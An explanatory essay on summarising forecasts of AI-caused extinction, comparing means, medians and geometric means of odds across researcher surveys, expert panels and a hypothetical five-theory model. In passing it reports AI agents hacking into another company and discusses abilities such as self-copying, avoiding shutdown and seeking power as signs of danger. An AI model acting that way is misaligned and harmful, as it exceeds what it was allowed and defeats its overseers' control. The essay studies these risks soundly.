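A single answer could have a large effect on the mean. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, but one superforecaster put it at 21.9% in the first stage of the tournament. In a group of fewer than 90 people, that answer alone adds more than 0.24 percentage points to the mean, which is over 2,400 times the median.

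Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, it asks them for the probability, with no deadline, that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question.

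AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample.

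Very different groups have also answered the same question or a similar one. People at a public event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

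In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

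| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI, risk per year to 2100 | 0.013% | 0.12% | Middle 90%: 0.000001% to 0.59% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same question | 10% | 18.3% | Middle 50%: 1% to 25% |
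| Harvard audience | Nearly the same question | 40–60% | 50.5% | – |
| Safety summit, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | – |
| Language models, November 2026 | Same question as AI researchers | 10.0% | 10.2% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | – | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | – | – |

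As in the five-theory example, a minority of high estimates pulls the researchers' mean well above their median. The mean and median nearly coincide for the Harvard audience, whose answers centred on 50% and so had as much room to spread upwards as downwards. They also coincide for the language models, whose estimates hardly differed. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

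The geometric mean of odds is undefined for the 2023 researchers because some of them answered 0% and others answered 100%. Calculating it requires altering some answers first.

### What a headline median hides

Between 2023 and 2024, the researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled from 5% to 10%, while their mean rose by about an eighth. A journalist could truthfully report that their estimate had doubled, citing the median, or that it had risen slightly, citing the mean.

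The doubling also depended on very few people. AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question in the later survey, and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, according to Portfolio. If 2% of the researchers had answered just below 10% instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%.

A reader who sees only the median also learns nothing about the most worried researchers. In the pooled answers, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, and the mean was 18.2%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less. Even if everybody else gave the highest answer these shares allow, the most worried 26% would still account for about half of the mean.

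Each answer also leaves out some of the respondent's own uncertainty, as in the survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts for ranges as well as best guesses on many questions about AI. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between people, and the other half came from each person's own uncertainty, which a survey misses if it collects only one number per person.

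The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group thought too little was known to make an estimate. A median of the numerical answers would leave out the third group.

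Low estimates may also assume that governments will act. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. One of Hanania's readers makes the same point about optimists in general, and adds that their optimism is then no argument against regulation.

The same figure can refer to different events. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction within a decade. The researchers' 10% includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, while the LEAP experts' 10% covers disasters that most of humanity would survive and assumes rapid progress. Probabilities rise when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but a million deaths or $100 billion in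 losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

LEAP's published figures are not enough to calculate a single mean risk across its two scenarios. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of a share of votes, not a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. Every expert could expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes while being sure that another scenario would get more. Calculating the mean risk would also require the mean forecast in each scenario, and medians cannot replace it.

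The wording of a question can change the answer. In 2023, researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI than to the same outcome caused by any AI advances, although the second includes the first. The effect was much larger when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction from any cause by 2100. Their median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

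*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, along with biased samples, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Using the mean or the median does not correct for a badly worded question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts in particular for how it framed its question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is.

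### Changing the five-theory example

Optimists and pessimists would want to change different parts of the five-theory example, depending on how a regulator summarises it. The table shows one change at a time.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Double theory E's weight to 6%, taken from A | 4.53% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Exclude theory E and scale up the other weights | 0.96% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
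| Lower theory A's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million | 2.73% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Move 10 points of weight from B to A | 2.73% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Move 21 points of weight from B to C | 2.92% | 1% | 0.18% |

If the regulator uses the mean, optimists and pessimists will argue mostly about theory E. A pessimist can raise the mean from 2.73% to 4.5% by getting three more percentage points of weight for the theory. An optimist can lower the mean to 0.96% by getting it excluded.

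The optimist has the harder task if the regulator also sets a risk limit of 1%. With the other theories unchanged, theory E's weight would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%, so the optimist would need to be about 99.9% sure that the theory is false, rather than 97%. The optimist could instead accept the 3% weight, but would then have to argue that safeguards would reduce the risk under theory E from 60% to about 2%.

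When so much depends on one theory, people will also argue about whether to include it in the analysis. American agencies argued over whether to include LLNL's fifth ground-motion expert, but they could at least compare his model with measurements from a real earthquake.

Under the median, optimists and pessimists have little reason to argue about theory E. Even if the pessimist proved that E implied certain catastrophe, the median would stay at 0.1%. They would argue instead about how to divide the weight among the mild theories. An optimist could lower the median to 0.01% by showing that ten points of theory B's weight belong to A, while a pessimist would have to move 21 points from B to C to raise it to 1%.

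The 85th percentile is 1% in every row of the table. To raise it to 10%, a pessimist would have to show that theories D and E together deserve more than 15% of the weight, compared with 10% at present.

If the regulator uses the geometric mean of the odds, the main issue becomes how confident the optimists are. Lowering theory A's risk to 1 in 100 million divides that mean by 40, although no test could distinguish the new risk from the old one. Optimists would also have to answer Ord and colleagues' objection that the argument behind such a low figure may be flawed.

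A pessimist's confidence can have a similar effect. If catastrophe were certain under theory E, the geometric mean of odds would give a risk of 100%, however small the theory's weight. If the probability under theory E were 99.9999%, the result would be only 0.16%, because the theory's weight is low.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

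At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their changes were not due to arguments made during the project. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

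How much progress the project made depends on how the groups' forecasts are combined. Suppose each group is a branch with half the weight, and its median forecast is the branch's risk. The mean fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The geometric mean of odds fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%, because a small increase in the sceptics' median offset most of that decrease. The median of the combined distribution is the sceptics' 0.12%, but it would have been 20% if one more concerned forecaster had joined.

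The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. The institute wanted questions that would be settled by 2030, and estimated how far each answer would shift the forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would give the sceptics the real-world demonstration they found more persuasive than theory, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group because years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing.

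Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute expected a crux this good to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were even weaker cruxes.

The best cruxes for the two groups were mostly different. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A regulator who uses the mean should usually care more about the concerned group's cruxes, because that group's estimate accounts for over 99% of the mean. Doubling the sceptics' estimate to 0.24% would raise the mean by only 0.06 percentage points, while halving the concerned group's estimate would lower it by 5 points. The sceptics' cruxes would matter to the mean only if they could raise the sceptics'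 estimate to several per cent.

These forecasts are more than three years old, and the sceptics might answer differently now. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This demonstrates real harmful behaviour, although hacking is not the same as self-copying or avoiding shutdown.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability of very bad outcomes from AI was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Those outcomes included large falls in population and very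 low well-being as well as extinction.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. One commenter on the project suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments because they have more to explain. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had not convinced people chosen for their good judgement.

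This dispute directly affects how much weight theory E should get. Anyone who thinks long theoretical arguments seldom predict the future correctly has a reason to give it a low weight, but would need a remarkable record of failed arguments to justify a weight as low as 0.1%.

### Whether such figures should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these summaries. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful and are highly misleading. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. People tend to trust a risk estimate more when it comes as a number, even if the number is a guess.

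They also argue that a policymaker who acts on a probability has to give the public reasons for it, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

The surveys support much of this criticism, since the wording and format of a question changed the answers so much.

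One reply is again that doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that governments must set priorities, and that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. Another is that an unreliable estimate could as easily be too low as too high.

Another reply is that rough figures may be good enough. One of Hanania's readers thinks that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for much the same policy. This reasoning holds when every plausible figure is on the same side of the threshold for action. It would not help a regulator with a 1% risk limit in the five-theory example, where the mean and the median are on opposite sides of that limit.

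A logic tree partly provides the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. A survey reports that the median researcher said 10% and gives no reasons, whereas an analyst with a logic tree has to list the theories and defend each weight, so critics can say which weight they reject. But reasonable people could still reject a 3% weight for theory E, so publishing the reasoning does not fully answer the political argument.

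A defender of regulation could also apply the political argument to developers. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes other people to the risk, and its belief that the system is safe may be just as controversial. The disagreement is then about whether the government must justify restricting the developer or the developer must justify putting the public at risk, and no summary of the probabilities can decide that.

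Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a greater problem for the mean than for the median, because the mean depends heavily on the weight given to a theory that nobody can test.

### Applying the mean to benefits

If unlikely disasters count in proportion to their probability, unlikely benefits should too. LEAP asked experts about AI's possible benefits in June and July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median forecasts.

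| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 but gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

The less likely figure could dominate an average because growth compounds. For example, an economy that grows by 5% a year for 50 years becomes 11.5 times larger, and one that grows by 10% becomes 117 times larger. If the theory with 5% growth has a weight of 0.9 and the theory with 10% growth has a weight of 0.1, the median is 11.5 times and the mean is 22 times, with over half of the mean coming from the less likely theory.

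Economic output is an imperfect measure of benefit, though. The forecasters expected life satisfaction to change little, even with rapid progress. An analyst who averages output may therefore overstate how much people would benefit if the extreme theory were true.

The same asymmetry can appear in the five-theory example. Suppose deploying the system brings a benefit of 2 units under theories with 97% of the weight and 200 units under a theory with the other 3%. The median benefit is 2 units and the mean is 7.94. A catastrophe is again a loss of 100 units. The table gives the benefit minus the expected loss.

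| | Median benefit (2 units) | Mean benefit (7.94 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk (expected loss of 0.1 units) | +1.90 | +7.84 |
| Mean risk (expected loss of 2.73 units) | −0.73 | +5.21 |

Only the combination of mean risk and median benefit counts against deployment, so a pessimist who insists on the mean for losses has to use it for benefits too, or explain why the two should be treated differently. The optimist is now the one defending a theory with a low weight and enormous consequences, while the pessimist asks why it deserves a weight of 3% rather than 0.1%.

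The pessimist can reply that a theory that predicts large benefits may also predict large risks. One of Hanania's readers argues that an AI clever enough to cure all diseases would also be much more capable of killing everyone. LEAP's forecasts fit this argument, since the median expert forecasts were that rapid progress would bring both longer lives and a higher risk of catastrophe.

An analyst should therefore combine benefits and losses within each theory before averaging. If the 200-unit benefit is possible only under theory E, there is a 60% chance that a catastrophe will prevent it. That chance reduces the benefit's contribution to the mean from 6 units to 2.4, and the overall advantage of deployment from 5.2 units to about 1.6.

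The case for waiting before an irreversible deployment still applies, but waiting also delays AI's benefits. In LEAP's median forecasts, rapid progress would prevent about 1.1 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 alone.
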